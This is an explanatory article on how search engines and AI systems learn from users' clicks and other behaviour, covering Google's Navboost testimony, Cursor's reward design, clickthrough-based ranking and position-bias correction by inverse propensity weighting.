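# How AI Systems Learn from Their Users' Behaviour, and How Earlier Users Shape Later Outputs

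## What it means for a system to learn from its users' behaviour

Many AI systems change according to how people use them. Search engines, recommendation systems, coding assistants and chatbots record what their users click, keep, rate or dispute, and the companies behind them use those records to decide what the systems will show next. The companies mostly combine the records of many people, so what one person sees depends on what earlier users did. This complicates the common assumption that each AI system serves the goals of a single operator (the person or organisation that creates, runs and controls it). Users also influence what the system does, usually without knowing it.

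Suppose two people in Ohio search for "norton pub" on their phones a month apart. The first gets the website of a publisher called Norton at the top. During that month, many people in Rochester, New York, look up a local pub of that name and click on its page, so the second person gets the Rochester pub, which is no use to them. This scenario is invented, but the query is real. It comes from an internal Google newsletter of August 2014, which a government lawyer read out in the US antitrust case against the company, as recorded in the *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Google's staff had found that people at desktop computers meant the publisher and people on phones wanted a pub. Among phone users, the most-clicked and third most-clicked results were both about the Rochester pub, and the staff expected that to disappoint people who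 lived elsewhere. Pandu Nayak, the Google engineer on the witness stand, agreed that location matters. He added that Google has separate ways of fetching nearby businesses, so clicks were never the only thing that decided the order.

### The cycle in five steps

What happened between Ana's search and Ben's is a cycle with five steps:

1. The system shows something, such as a page of links, a line of suggested code or an answer.
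2. Users act on it. They click, scroll past, accept, delete or write back.
3. Software logs those actions.
4. Engineers, or programs they have written, turn the log into a training signal: a judgement about which outputs were good and which were bad.
5. The updated system serves the next user, whose actions go into the log in turn.

The usual name for this is a feedback loop, because the system's outputs influence the behaviour that later trains it.

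What a system can learn from its users' behaviour depends a good deal on the design of the screen. In internal slides that became a trial exhibit, Google staff described a page of ten blue links as a silent question to the user about which result is best. The titles and snippets give the user enough background to answer, and the click is the answer. The slides also describe a design that worked less well. Some information cards opened fully only after an extra tap, and on certain cards users had too little information to know what the tap would show. Engineers can learn very little from a tap on one of those cards, although it looks the same in the log as an informed choice.

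Step four is the hard one, because a log doesn't record the user's opinion. It might record which link a user clicked, how long the pointer hovered over it and how quickly the user came back. The speaker's notes in Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), another internal slide deck from the trial, describe how engineers infer opinions from this behaviour. They start with a small set of results whose quality they already know, look at how users behaved around the good and bad ones, and then search for the same patterns in the rest of the log. According to the notes, this yields only statistical correlations. When someone clicks three results for one query, for example, the query was probably hard and all three pages were bad, and the engineers have to work out which was the most promising. People at Google had worked on inferring opinions from behaviour for more than 15 years.

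Training adjusts a model's many internal numbers, a little at a time, so that its outputs score higher. This score is called the reward signal, and here it is computed wholly or partly from what users did.

The code editor Cursor, for example, has a Tab feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates how the feature is trained with a simplified reward: 0.75 points if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training on this reward pushes the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes account of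 the size of the suggestion, among other things. Programmers supply the acceptances and rejections, but Cursor decides how many points each is worth. If it had chosen 0.9 and −0.1, the threshold would have been 0.1, and the same behaviour would have trained the model to make suggestions much more often.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Microsoft's *Pattern 15D*, design guidance for AI products, draws the standard distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is evidence of what users want, inferred from ordinary behaviour such as clicks, edits, follow-up messages and the time spent on a page (dwell time).

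Explicit and implicit feedback can be hard to tell apart in conversation. A user who tells a chatbot "no, I wanted a table" is judging the response, but the user's aim is to get a table. If the company later trains on the message, it counts as implicit feedback, since the user was not trying to improve the system. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats such conversations as an abundant source of implicit feedback that the field has lacked an effective way to learn from. Most work on aligning language models has relied instead on explicit feedback, in which people or other AI models rank or score responses for that purpose. The drawback, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), is that users have to interrupt what they are doing to rate anything. Implicit feedback avoids the interruption but introduces selection bias,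 because the responses that users react to are not a representative sample of all responses.

Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, is decent evidence that the user who gave it was pleased. But when a company adds up everyone's thumbs-ups and trains one system on the total, that total has most of the same problems as clicks. It over-represents people who bother to press the button, and it covers only answers that the system showed. It also reflects what pleased the raters, who may have wanted something different from the next person to ask. The feedback still needs interpreting, too. Microsoft warns in its guidance that a "like" on a social media post is not always a request for more posts of that sort.

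### Pooled learning and personalisation

Pooled feedback is feedback from many users that a company combines to update one system serving all of them. With personalisation, a user's own history changes only that user's results. For example, Ben's Google results depend on pooled feedback if they would change after Google erased everybody's history except his, and they are personalised if they would change after Google erased only his.

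Many systems learn from both the individual user and other users. A film service that recommends a thriller to Ben uses his viewing history along with patterns found in millions of other people's viewing. Without those patterns, the service could infer very little from Ben's history. Researchers are now combining the two sources in chatbots. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method for training language models on real conversations together with each user's long-term history, and reports improvements for individual users.

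A company can also take a middle course and pool feedback within a group of users. Nayak testified that Google keeps separate click data for different locations, and for phones and desktop computers. This is why phone users could get a pub while desktop users got a publisher. The Rochester result came from a group that was still too broad for the query. Nayak thought mistakes like this did users little harm. Phone users who search for Bank of America tend to want a map of branches and cash machines, and if Google put the bank's home page first, they would only have to scroll down a bit. That reasoning is fair for a list of links, where the alternatives stay on the page, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot, which usually gives one answer.

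The *Logging & Ranking* notes compare pooled learning to a potluck dinner, where each guest brings one dish and can eat from all of them. The comparison captures the benefits, since nobody could cook that much alone, but potluck guests know they are bringing a dish, while users may not know they are contributing. The slides about the ten blue links advise staff to turn the tables on users "unobtrusively", and Microsoft's guidance lists as a common pitfall that people do not realise their public ratings are training anything.

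### Counting and generalising

A system can use pooled behaviour without machine learning, simply by counting. Google's Navboost component does this by recording which pages people clicked for which queries. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* quotes testimony from Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, who objected to the word "trains" for Navboost and said, "It's just a big table." One row might record that a certain page got two clicks for a certain query, and another that a different page got three.

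A table is easy to understand and, in principle, easy to correct. If the clicks for "norton pub" are misleading, an engineer can find the row. But the table contains no data for a query that nobody has typed before or a page that nobody has clicked.

A trained model can handle both, because training changes internal numbers that the model uses for every query. After enough examples in which phone users typed a name followed by "pub" and chose somewhere to drink, a model could generalise, ranking pubs higher for a name that appears nowhere in the log. Generalising also lets a model learn more from each click. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies ruling in the Google case, found that RankEmbed, one of the company's later ranking models, learned from a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models had needed and gave better results.

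Generalising makes influence very hard to trace. With a table, only people who typed Ben's query can have affected his result through their clicks, but with a trained model, people who typed quite different things have affected it too, and an engineer has no row to look up. Nayak told the court that handing all of ranking to deep learning (the kind of machine learning behind these models) would be risky, because it would make the system very hard to control. Google uses counts for what it has seen often and models for the rest.

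### How often the system changes

How soon one person's behaviour affects what the next person sees depends on how often the company updates the system. If it retrained the system once a year, Ana and Ben would most likely have seen the same page. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, most providers of language models release a new one every few months, and train it on a fixed set of data or on the work of paid labellers. Cursor updates its models much more often. Its Tab model completes the whole cycle in about two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a new version of Cursor's coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. At that rate, a system would be updated about 140 times in the month between Ana's search and Ben's.

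A system can take in new behaviour quickly and still give weight to what people wanted a year ago. Navboost, for example, holds 13 months of clicks, and before 2017 it held 18.

### Why companies use these signals

Companies use behavioural signals mostly because they are cheap, plentiful and current. Google employs some 16,000 human raters around the world to judge search results, and each judgement costs money. Clicks are a free by-product of people searching, although the 15 years engineers have spent working out what they mean must have cost money. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, far more than any team of labellers could review. Volume also matters for learning. Nayak agreed that Google could not train RankBrain, one of its ranking models, on raters' judgements alone.

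Raters also have to guess what users meant. One internal Google slide contrasted users, who may have years of experience with a topic, with raters, who get a few minutes to grasp it. Nayak partly disagreed, saying that raters stand in for typical users and that people do search more when raters' scores go up.

Nayak agreed that RankBrain could not take new events into account without regular retraining. He did not agree that fresher data is always better, and gave a search for a turkey recipe as a case where it may not be.

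Behaviour is not suitable training data for every purpose, however. The court found that Google does not use click data in the first and largest stage of training its Gemini language models, because it considered doing so and decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. Google is cautious about clicks even in search. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes from the remedies stage of the case, states that Google avoids building a system that simply predicts clicks because people can easily manipulate them and they are a poor proxy for whether a user was well served.

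## How search engines turn clicks into rankings

The number of clicks a page gets, which Google records in its Navboost table, is a poor measure of the page's quality. Users can click only on what they can see, so a page with many clicks may just be the best of a bad list. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) proposed interpreting clicks as comparisons between pages.

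### Clicks as comparisons

Evidence against treating clicks as grades came from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science. Its developers tried three ranking methods, and people who judged the results found large differences in quality. But the average position of the clicked links, over about 1,400 queries, was close to sixth for all three methods. Users were apparently choosing the most promising of the ten or so links they looked at, however good or bad those links were.

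A click reveals a preference for that link over the ones the user skipped above it. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the software records that the third beats both the first and the second. It records no comparison with the fourth, which the user may never have seen. In the paper's example, a user clicks results 1, 3 and 7. That yields five comparisons, because 3 beats 2, and 7 beats 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 yields none, since there was nothing above it to skip. This method assumes that people read from the top down, which researchers later checked by tracking users' eyes.

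To turn comparisons into a ranking, Joachims adapted the support vector machine, a standard method for finding weights that separate two groups of examples. Software first describes how well a page *d* matches a query *q* with a list of numbers called features, written Φ(*q*, *d*). A list of weights, *w*, sets how much each feature counts. The page's score is the weighted sum *w*·Φ(*q*, *d*), and the search engine sorts pages by score. For every comparison in which a user preferred page *i* to page *j*, training tries to satisfy this constraint:

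*w*·Φ(*q*, *d*ᵢ) ≥ *w*·Φ(*q*, *d*ⱼ) + 1 − ξ

The preferred page's score should exceed the other page's by a margin of at least 1. Each comparison has its own slack, ξ, which is the amount by which the scores fall short of that margin, or zero if they meet it. Training chooses the weights that minimise ½*w*·*w* + *C* × (total slack). The first term keeps the weights small, so that training can't reach the margin just by inflating every score. The constant *C* sets how heavily shortfalls count. Finding the weights that satisfy the most comparisons is computationally intractable in general, so training penalises the total slack as a practical approximation.

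Take "norton pub" again, with two features and invented values. The first feature is the share of the query's words that appear in the page's title. The second is 1 if another search engine has the page in its top ten, and 0 otherwise. The publisher's home page comes first with (0.5, 1), an unrelated page comes second with (0, 1), and the website of a small local pub comes third with (1, 0). Weights of 1 and 2 would produce this order, with scores of 2.5, 2 and 1. The user skips two results and clicks the pub, which gives two constraints:

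- pub over publisher: 0.5*w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 1 − ξ₁
- pub over unrelated page: *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 1 − ξ₂

With the old weights the left-hand sides are −1.5 and −1, so the slacks are 2.5 and 2. If *C* penalises slack heavily enough, training changes the weights to 0.4 and −0.8. The pub now scores 0.4, the publisher −0.6 and the unrelated page −0.8, so both constraints hold with no slack.

The new weights rank the pages correctly for this query, but the second weight makes no sense because it lowers a page's score for being in another engine's top ten. One click is far too little to learn from. Joachims used a few hundred queries and added 50 artificial comparisons for every clicked page, each placing that page above a randomly chosen candidate. These comparisons kept the learned ranking fairly close to the rankings it started from.

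In the main test, about 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used Striver, an experimental search engine that gathered results from Google and four other engines and re-ranked them. After about three weeks, the log held 260 queries with at least one click, and Joachims trained the ranking on those. To compare the learned ranking with Google's, Striver merged the two into a single list, so that a user reading down the page saw almost equal numbers of links from each and couldn't tell which was which. Over 88 queries, users clicked more links from the learned ranking 29 times and more from Google's 13 times. The rest were ties or had no clicks. The difference was statistically significant, but the learned ranking relied partly on Google's, because a place in Google's top ten was the feature with the second-largest weight.

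Pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, also got a positive weight. That suits AI researchers but would not suit most other people. Since the feedback was pooled, a new member of the group would have seen CiteSeer pages ranked higher without clicking on anything. Joachims left open how big such a group should be. A larger group supplies more clicks, but its members are less likely to want the same things.

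### Adding behaviour to a commercial search engine

Twenty colleagues in one department are an easier case than the users of a big search engine. The search engine's logs are much noisier, and its engineers have already tuned the ranking heavily, so clicks might add nothing. Agichtein, Brill and Dumais tested whether clicks could still improve the ranking in *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, published in 2006 from Microsoft Research. They used eight weeks of records from users who had agreed to take part, covering more than 12 million interactions with a major search engine, and compared rankings on a random sample of 3,000 queries.

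For each pair of query and page, they averaged the behaviour of everyone who had typed that query and turned it into features. Some features described clicks, such as how often people chose the page and whether they also clicked the result directly above or below it. Others described what people did afterwards, including how long they spent on the page and on the rest of its website. A third group counted the words that the query shared with the page's title and summary, because users can often judge a page from those without opening it.

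Many of the features measured how far behaviour departed from normal. If people click whatever is in second place 15% of the time, but click one particular page there 25% of the time, that page's click deviation is 0.10. Subtracting the 15% removes the share of clicks that any page would get in that position. The researchers did the same for time spent on a page.

Human judges had graded about 30 results for each query on a six-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect", and Agichtein and colleagues trained a neural network called RankNet to match those grades. RankNet learned which patterns of user behaviour tended to go with a good result as defined by the judges, whereas in the comparison method the clicks themselves define what the ranking should achieve. Google's staff described much the same approach as RankNet's in the slides about inferring opinions from logs.

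The table gives the share of queries for which the top result was relevant, meaning judges graded it "Good" or better. The simple ranking is BM25F, a formula that mainly matches words but also uses some information about links. The full ranking used hundreds of features and was representative of the best commercial systems of the time.

| Ranking | All test queries: without behaviour | All test queries: with behaviour | Queries with behaviour data: without | Queries with behaviour data: with |
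|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50.3% | 62.0% | 52.5% | 68.7% |
| Full | 59.7% | 62.9% | 63.2% | 69.3% |

The paper's headline gain of "as much as 31%" is the rise from 52.5% to 68.7%. This is the most favourable comparison available, because it starts from the simple ranking and leaves out queries without behaviour data, which were more than half of the test set. Against the full ranking, the relative gain was 10% on queries with data and about 5% overall, which is still respectable for a system that engineers had already tuned. More strikingly, the simple formula with behaviour (62.0%) beat the full ranking without it (59.7%), so a few dozen facts about what users did helped more than hundreds of facts about the pages.

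Clicks alone improved the results less. When Agichtein and colleagues moved every clicked page to the top, ordered by clicks, the simple ranking's score rose from 50.3% to 57.7%. Using behaviour helped most with queries that the engine had handled badly, but it reduced accuracy on those it already handled well. The researchers guessed that such queries usually have one right answer, such as a company's home page, and that the clicks further down came from people who wanted something else, which would be another form of the Rochester pub problem.

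### What Google keeps from its users

The fullest public account of a working system is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which held that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The court found that user data improves every stage of a search. It helps Google decide which websites its software should visit and how often, and which pages to store so that common queries have answers.

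Google learns about words as well as pages from its users. A person who misspells a query will often retype it with another spelling, and the engine can infer a likely correction from the two attempts. Synonyms and autocomplete also draw on earlier queries. Earlier users' corrections therefore help later users who make similar mistakes, even if the earlier users never clicked on a result.

Query-based Salient Terms, or QBST, is a signal (Google's word for any measurement used in ranking) that links queries to the words a relevant page should display prominently. For "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue", those words are "White House". Google trains QBST on about 13 months of user data, the same period that Navboost covers. Eric Lehman, the former Google engineer, called both of them memorisation systems. Navboost stores clicks, so it has no data for a page published this morning. QBST can still match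 a new page about the White House to the query because the page already contains the words QBST stores.

Google can use Navboost to look up either the pages that people chose for a query or the queries that led people to a page, according to the notes of Pandu Nayak's call published by the U.S. Department of Justice. A companion system called Glue covers maps, images and everything else on the results page besides the ordinary links. Its data includes where users hovered their pointers and how long they stayed on the page, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the later ruling on remedies.

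Google combines these signals in a way that is less like RankNet than one might expect. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records an explanation by Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent many years developing Navboost. The base score for a page's relevance combines links from other pages, the words on the page and clicks, measured by how long earlier users stayed on the page before going back to the results. Engineers build nearly all the signals by hand. For most, they fit a curve to data on pages, clicks and raters' labels, then choose the thresholds at which the signal takes effect. Kim said they do this so that they know what to fix when something breaks, whereas Microsoft relies on complex learned systems that are harder to repair.

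Kim was speaking to Google's lawyers and its expert witness while the company was arguing that sharing its data would let rivals copy its work. He therefore had a reason to stress the engineering and how easily it could be copied. But Nayak also described the preference for parts that engineers can understand when he testified under oath in 2023, before the dispute over remedies began.

In 2024, about 2,500 internal documents describing components of Google Search leaked. They drew attention because they suggested that Google representatives had misled people about how the company ranks pages. Google warned against drawing conclusions from them. Kim acknowledged the leak in the notes released by the US Department of Justice, but said that the documents leave out the specific curves and thresholds. Without the curves, outsiders can use the component names to learn that Google records something,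 but not how much it matters. The leak added less about clicks than it might have, because witnesses had already described Navboost under oath in 2023.

### The advantage of having more users

Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that, as a result, Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing collects in more than 17 years. Bing can't catch up by collecting data for longer, because most data on what people wanted 17 years ago doesn't help rank today's news.

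Google also receives a wider range of queries than Bing. The economist Michael Whinston, an expert witness for the government, analysed 3.7 million distinct query phrases from the two engines. He found that 93% appeared only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both. On mobile devices, 98.4% appeared only on Google. These figures count each phrase once, however many people typed it, so they don't mean that Bing lacks data for 93% of searches. Popular queries would be among the 2% that appeared on both engines. The gap is in the "long tail" of rare queries, which attract few clicks.

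The same findings also contain considerable evidence that search engines can manage with less user data. Google's older signals use up to a trillion training examples, while newer ones such as RankBrain and RankEmbed need about a billion. Ordinary software can also do some of the work that once needed user data. Neeva, a small search engine that relied partly on machine learning, built a spelling corrector without depending entirely on data from its users.

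Nayak testified that each additional piece of data adds less value than the one before, though the total value keeps rising a little. The court accepted this but found that the point at which returns start to diminish was "far from established". It also noted that Google still pays to store and process enormous amounts of user data, which it would have little reason to do if the last few months' worth were useless. For a search engine with very little data, even a small addition can make a noticeable difference.

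In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal logs to measure how results for previously unseen queries improve as Bing collects more data. They measured quality by click-through rate, which is how often users click on what the engine shows them. This rate rose logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same amount. They estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

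That is a small gain for such a well-known advantage, but the estimate depends on strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest. Click-through rate is also a crude measure of quality because, as LASER showed, people click on the best of the results they get. An average could also hide a large improvement on a minority of difficult queries.

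Even a modest advantage might grow if it reinforced itself. The court described such a loop in its 2025 ruling, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025). More data improves the results, better results attract users and advertisers, and the extra revenue helps pay for contracts that bring in still more users and data. An experiment by Allcott and colleagues offers evidence on how strongly the quality of results affects the number of users. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing and, for part of this group, reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These people noticed that the results were less relevant. Bing's share among them fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data were also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. If people are that slow to leave a search engine with visibly worse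 results, the loop works slowly, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the experiment covered.

### What language models have changed

A large language model can judge whether a page matches a query without click data. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, tested whether such judgements could replace clicks in training. They had an open model from the Qwen family label about 2.6 million pairs of queries and pages, then compared ranking models trained on its labels with ranking models trained on clicks. The data included a large set from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The labelling method that worked best, in which the model graded a whole list of results at once, took 7.6 hours on eight processors, which would cost about $50 at the rental price the researchers give.

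The rankings trained on clicks did better on frequent queries, and those trained on the model's labels did better on queries of middle and low frequency. When thousands of people have typed a query, most of the top results already match its words, and clicks show which of them people find trustworthy or useful. The model's labels can miss this because they are based only on the text. Rare queries have few clicks to learn from, so the labels are more useful there. The best results came from combining clicks and labels, with the weight of each set according to the query's frequency.

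If the same holds elsewhere, Google's large collection of rare queries may be less of an advantage than Whinston's percentages suggest, because a rival can now buy passable labels for such queries. But Yu and colleagues still relied partly on user data. Real people had typed the queries, and the model labelled only the top ten or so results that an existing search engine had picked out. A company with few users would have to get both the queries and the results from somewhere else.

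Google uses language models alongside its older ranking signals. Lehman testified that MUM, a language model that came close to human performance on some of Google's ranking tests, "definitely" did not replace Navboost or QBST. Navboost can outperform the language models on freshness. Neeva co-founder Sridhar Ramaswamy told the court that clicks still help enormously in finding the most relevant pages for a query. Lehman expected the role of user data to shrink but not disappear.

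That testimony dates from 2023 and may be out of date. By January 2025, according to notes released by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role. Its machine-learning models were also using shorter stretches of data, such as 90 or 60 days. Nayak had testified that a later version of RankEmbed was particularly helpful with rare queries, but according to the notes, RankEmbed is strong on common queries and can do poorly on rare ones. The two statements may concern different versions.

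Clicks also influence chatbots indirectly, because a chatbot can look things up while it answers, which is called grounding. Gemini does this through FastSearch, which quickly returns a short list of web pages. FastSearch ranks those pages with signals from RankEmbed, which Google trains on search logs and human raters' scores. Someone who asks the Gemini app about a new restaurant may therefore get an answer drawn from pages that ranked highly partly because of what other people clicked in Google Search. In the 2025 case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found no proof that this makes Gemini's answers better than its competitors' answers.

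## Why clicks mislead, and how rankings correct for position

The number of clicks a page gets depends on its position in the search results as well as its quality. People mostly start at the top of the list and stop before the end, so a good page in eighth place can get fewer clicks than a mediocre one in first. Researchers call this effect position bias. An engine trained on raw clicks would partly be learning its own earlier ranking. To correct for that, engineers need to know how much of a page's click count comes from its position, which the click log doesn't record.

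### What people look at before they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they searched with Google. Every student got the same ten tasks, such as finding the home page of Michael Jordan the statistician, or naming the researcher who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The first phase had 34 students, and the eye tracker produced full data for 29 of them.

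The students read roughly from top to bottom, as the method of treating clicks as comparisons assumes. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%. They looked at the result just below their click only about half the time. Their attention dropped after the fifth or sixth result, where the visible part of the page usually ended. The top two results got almost equal attention, but students clicked the first far more often than the second.

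Students may have clicked Google's first result because it was usually better, or because it was first. To find out, the researchers ran a second phase in which software between the students and Google swapped the top two results for one group, reversed the whole page of results for another, and left the order unchanged for a third. This phase had 22 students, none of whom suspected anything, and produced usable eye data for 16 (six normal, five swapped, five reversed).

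On the reversed pages, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. So the students noticed that something was wrong with the results, but they didn't adjust very much. On a page of ten results, the average would have stayed at 2.66 if they had cared only about position, and moved to about 8.3 if they had cared only about quality and followed the good results down the page. It actually moved about a quarter of that distance. This is a crude calculation based on a handful of students, but it suggests that position strongly influenced their clicks.

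A result's position seemed to affect whether students clicked it as well as whether they looked at it. The researchers asked other people to judge how promising each result looked, then examined cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two. In the normal order, students chose the first result 19 times out of 20 when it was better, but chose the second only 2 times out of 7 when that was better. In the swapped group, they chose a better second result 7 times out of 17. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, because students seemed to rely on Google's ranking even when they could see both results. The counts are small, though the gap between 19 out of 20 and 2 out of 7 is statistically significant.

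Comparisons between results were much more reliable than raw clicks. When a student skipped one result and clicked a lower one, the judges agreed with that preference 81% of the time, compared with 90% agreement between two judges. Reversing the order of the results did not significantly change this accuracy. But a comparison with a skipped result can only be evidence for moving a lower result up, so an engine trained only on these comparisons tends to reverse its own ranking. Joachims's artificial comparisons of 2002 helped prevent this.

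### The examination model

A different approach keeps every click and adjusts its value for position. It starts from a simple model of how a click comes about:

P(click) = P(user examines the position) × P(result is relevant)

The first factor, the propensity, depends only on where the result appears, and the second depends only on the query and the page. In this model, a user who examines a result clicks it if and only if it is relevant to them. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) describes the model as still widely used because it is simple and works well.

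Suppose result A is in first place, where every user examines it, and is relevant to 20% of users. Result B is in third place, where 30% of users examine it, and is relevant to 50%. In 1,000 searches, A gets 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 200 clicks and B gets 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 150. A search engine that ranked by raw clicks would keep A on top, although B is relevant to more than twice as many users.

The correction, known as inverse propensity weighting, is to divide each click by its propensity:

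| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 searches | 200 | 150 |
| Propensity | 1 | 0.3 |
| Value of each click | 1 | 3.33 |
| Weighted clicks | 200 | 500 |

Each click on B represents the user who made it and about 2.3 others who would have wanted B but never looked that far down.

This works for any numbers, not just these. For a single search, let *e* be 1 if the user examines the result and 0 otherwise, and let *r* be 1 if the result is relevant to that user and 0 otherwise. A click, *c*, happens only when both are 1, so *c* = *e* × *r*. Write *p* for the propensity, the probability that *e* is 1. The average value of a weighted click is then:

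E[*c*/*p*] = P(*e* = 1) × P(*r* = 1) / *p* = *p* × P(*r* = 1) / *p* = P(*r* = 1)

The propensity *p* cancels, leaving the share of users to whom the result is relevant. Over *N* searches, the expected weighted count is *N* times that share, so it is proportional to relevance wherever the engine placed the result. The calculation requires *p* to be above zero and examination to be independent of relevance. It doesn't require anyone to interpret a missing click, which could mean the user disliked the result or never saw it.

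Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built this weighting into the training of a ranking model. They scored each proposed ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total was better because it meant those results were nearer the top. Engineers can't identify every relevant result from the log. But if they divide each clicked result's new position by its old propensity and add these up, the expected total is the same as if they had known every relevant result. The paper's training method, a version of the ranking support vector machine, therefore gives more weight to mistakes about a clicked result when that result was hard to see.

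Because this method learns from the features of pages, it doesn't need many searches for the same query. That makes it useful where queries rarely repeat, such as when searching a personal collection of documents.

Mistaken clicks don't necessarily change the ranking. Suppose users click every relevant result they examine, but also click 10% of the irrelevant ones. A's weighted count rises from 200 to 280 and B's from 500 to 550. The counts are no longer proportional to relevance, but B still ranks higher. Joachims and colleagues proved that, with enough data, mistaken clicks don't change which ranking is best, as long as users who examine a result are more likely to click it when it is relevant, and the rates of correct and mistaken clicks are the same at every position.

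### Estimating how often people look

In the example the propensities were given. A real engine has to estimate them, and most engines can't track their users' eyes.

The most direct way to estimate these propensities is to move results around at random. If the engine shows result A first in most searches but swaps it into third place in a random few, A is equally relevant in both groups, so any difference in clicks comes from position. If 20% of users click A in first place and 6% click it in third, the third position's propensity is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3 times the first's. Engineers need only these ratios, because multiplying all the propensities by the same number doesn't change the ranking. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. The lowest propensity they estimated was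 about 0.12. Swaps make the results slightly worse for the people who see them, but engineers need to make them in only a small part of the engine's traffic.

Engineers can sometimes avoid swaps by using variation that already exists. A company that tests two ranking methods side by side will often show the same page at different positions, and engineers can compare the clicks at each position in the same way. This is easier but riskier, because if the page moved up due to a news story that also made it more relevant, they would wrongly attribute the extra clicks to its position.

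If an engine never varies its ranking, it may be impossible to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. Suppose it has always shown A first and B third, and users click A in 20% of searches and B in 15%. Perhaps 30% of users examine the third position and B is relevant to half of them. Perhaps 60% examine it and B is relevant to a quarter of them. Or perhaps everybody examines it and B is relevant to only 15%, in which case A deserves its place. All three cases would produce the same clicks, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

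In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) worked out when clicks are enough to separate a page's relevance from the effect of its position. They studied two-tower models, a design popular in industry in which one neural network estimates relevance from a page's content and another estimates the effect of position. If one page has appeared in both first and second place, and another in both second and third, engineers can compare first place with third even if no page has appeared in both. They can also use similar pages instead of the same page, provided that the relevance model changes smoothly from one page to a similar one. In simulations with a suitable model, the researchers recovered the true position effects from rankings that never changed. In practice, the more features engineers use to describe each page, the fewer close matches they will find at other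 positions.

Even with good estimates, small propensities make the weighted totals vary widely. A page relevant to half of users, in a position that only 1% of them examine, gets about 5 clicks in 1,000 searches, each weighted by 100. The expected total is 500, which is correct, but 3 clicks would give 300 and 8 would give 800. In general, if *R* is the share of users to whom the page is relevant, the variance of the weighted click in one search is *R*/*p* − *R*², which grows rapidly as *p* approaches zero. For this page the standard deviation over 1,000 searches is about 223, compared with about 38 for B.

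The usual remedy is clipping, which raises any propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, each click on the page counts as 10 instead of 100. The total becomes much steadier, but it averages 50 when it should average 500. On small simulated data sets, Joachims and colleagues found that ignoring position gave better rankings than weighting without clipping. They also found that overestimating propensities is safer than underestimating them. If engineers believe that half of users examine B when only 30% do, B's weighted count is 300, which is too low but still above A's. If they believe that only 10% do, the count rises to 1,500, and B could overtake better pages.

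Standard methods estimate each propensity and each page's relevance as a single number, with no measure of uncertainty, even where quite different numbers would fit the clicks equally well. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis trained a model that instead gives a range of plausible values for each. They present it as a useful approximation, because in theory their training procedure could shrink every range to a single point.

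### What the model leaves out

Students in the eye-tracking study looked at the top two results about equally but still favoured the first. This contradicts the examination model, which assumes that position affects clicks only by affecting which results users look at. Random swaps deal with part of the problem because they measure the whole effect of position on clicks, including the effect of trust in the engine. But if trust leads people to click irrelevant pages at the top, dividing by the propensity doesn't remove those extra clicks. Later researchers proposed subtracting an estimate of them before dividing.

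The model also treats a click as a judgement of the page, although the user has seen only its title and a short extract. In the second phase of the Joachims and colleagues study, the preferences inferred from clicks matched judgements of the titles and extracts 83% of the time and judgements of the pages themselves 78% of the time. That difference is small and not statistically significant, but the pages dated from 2005, when site owners had less practice at writing titles that attract clicks. Position weighting doesn't correct for misleading titles. If B's title made the page sound better than it was, the weighting would multiply the undeserved clicks by 3.33 along with the rest.

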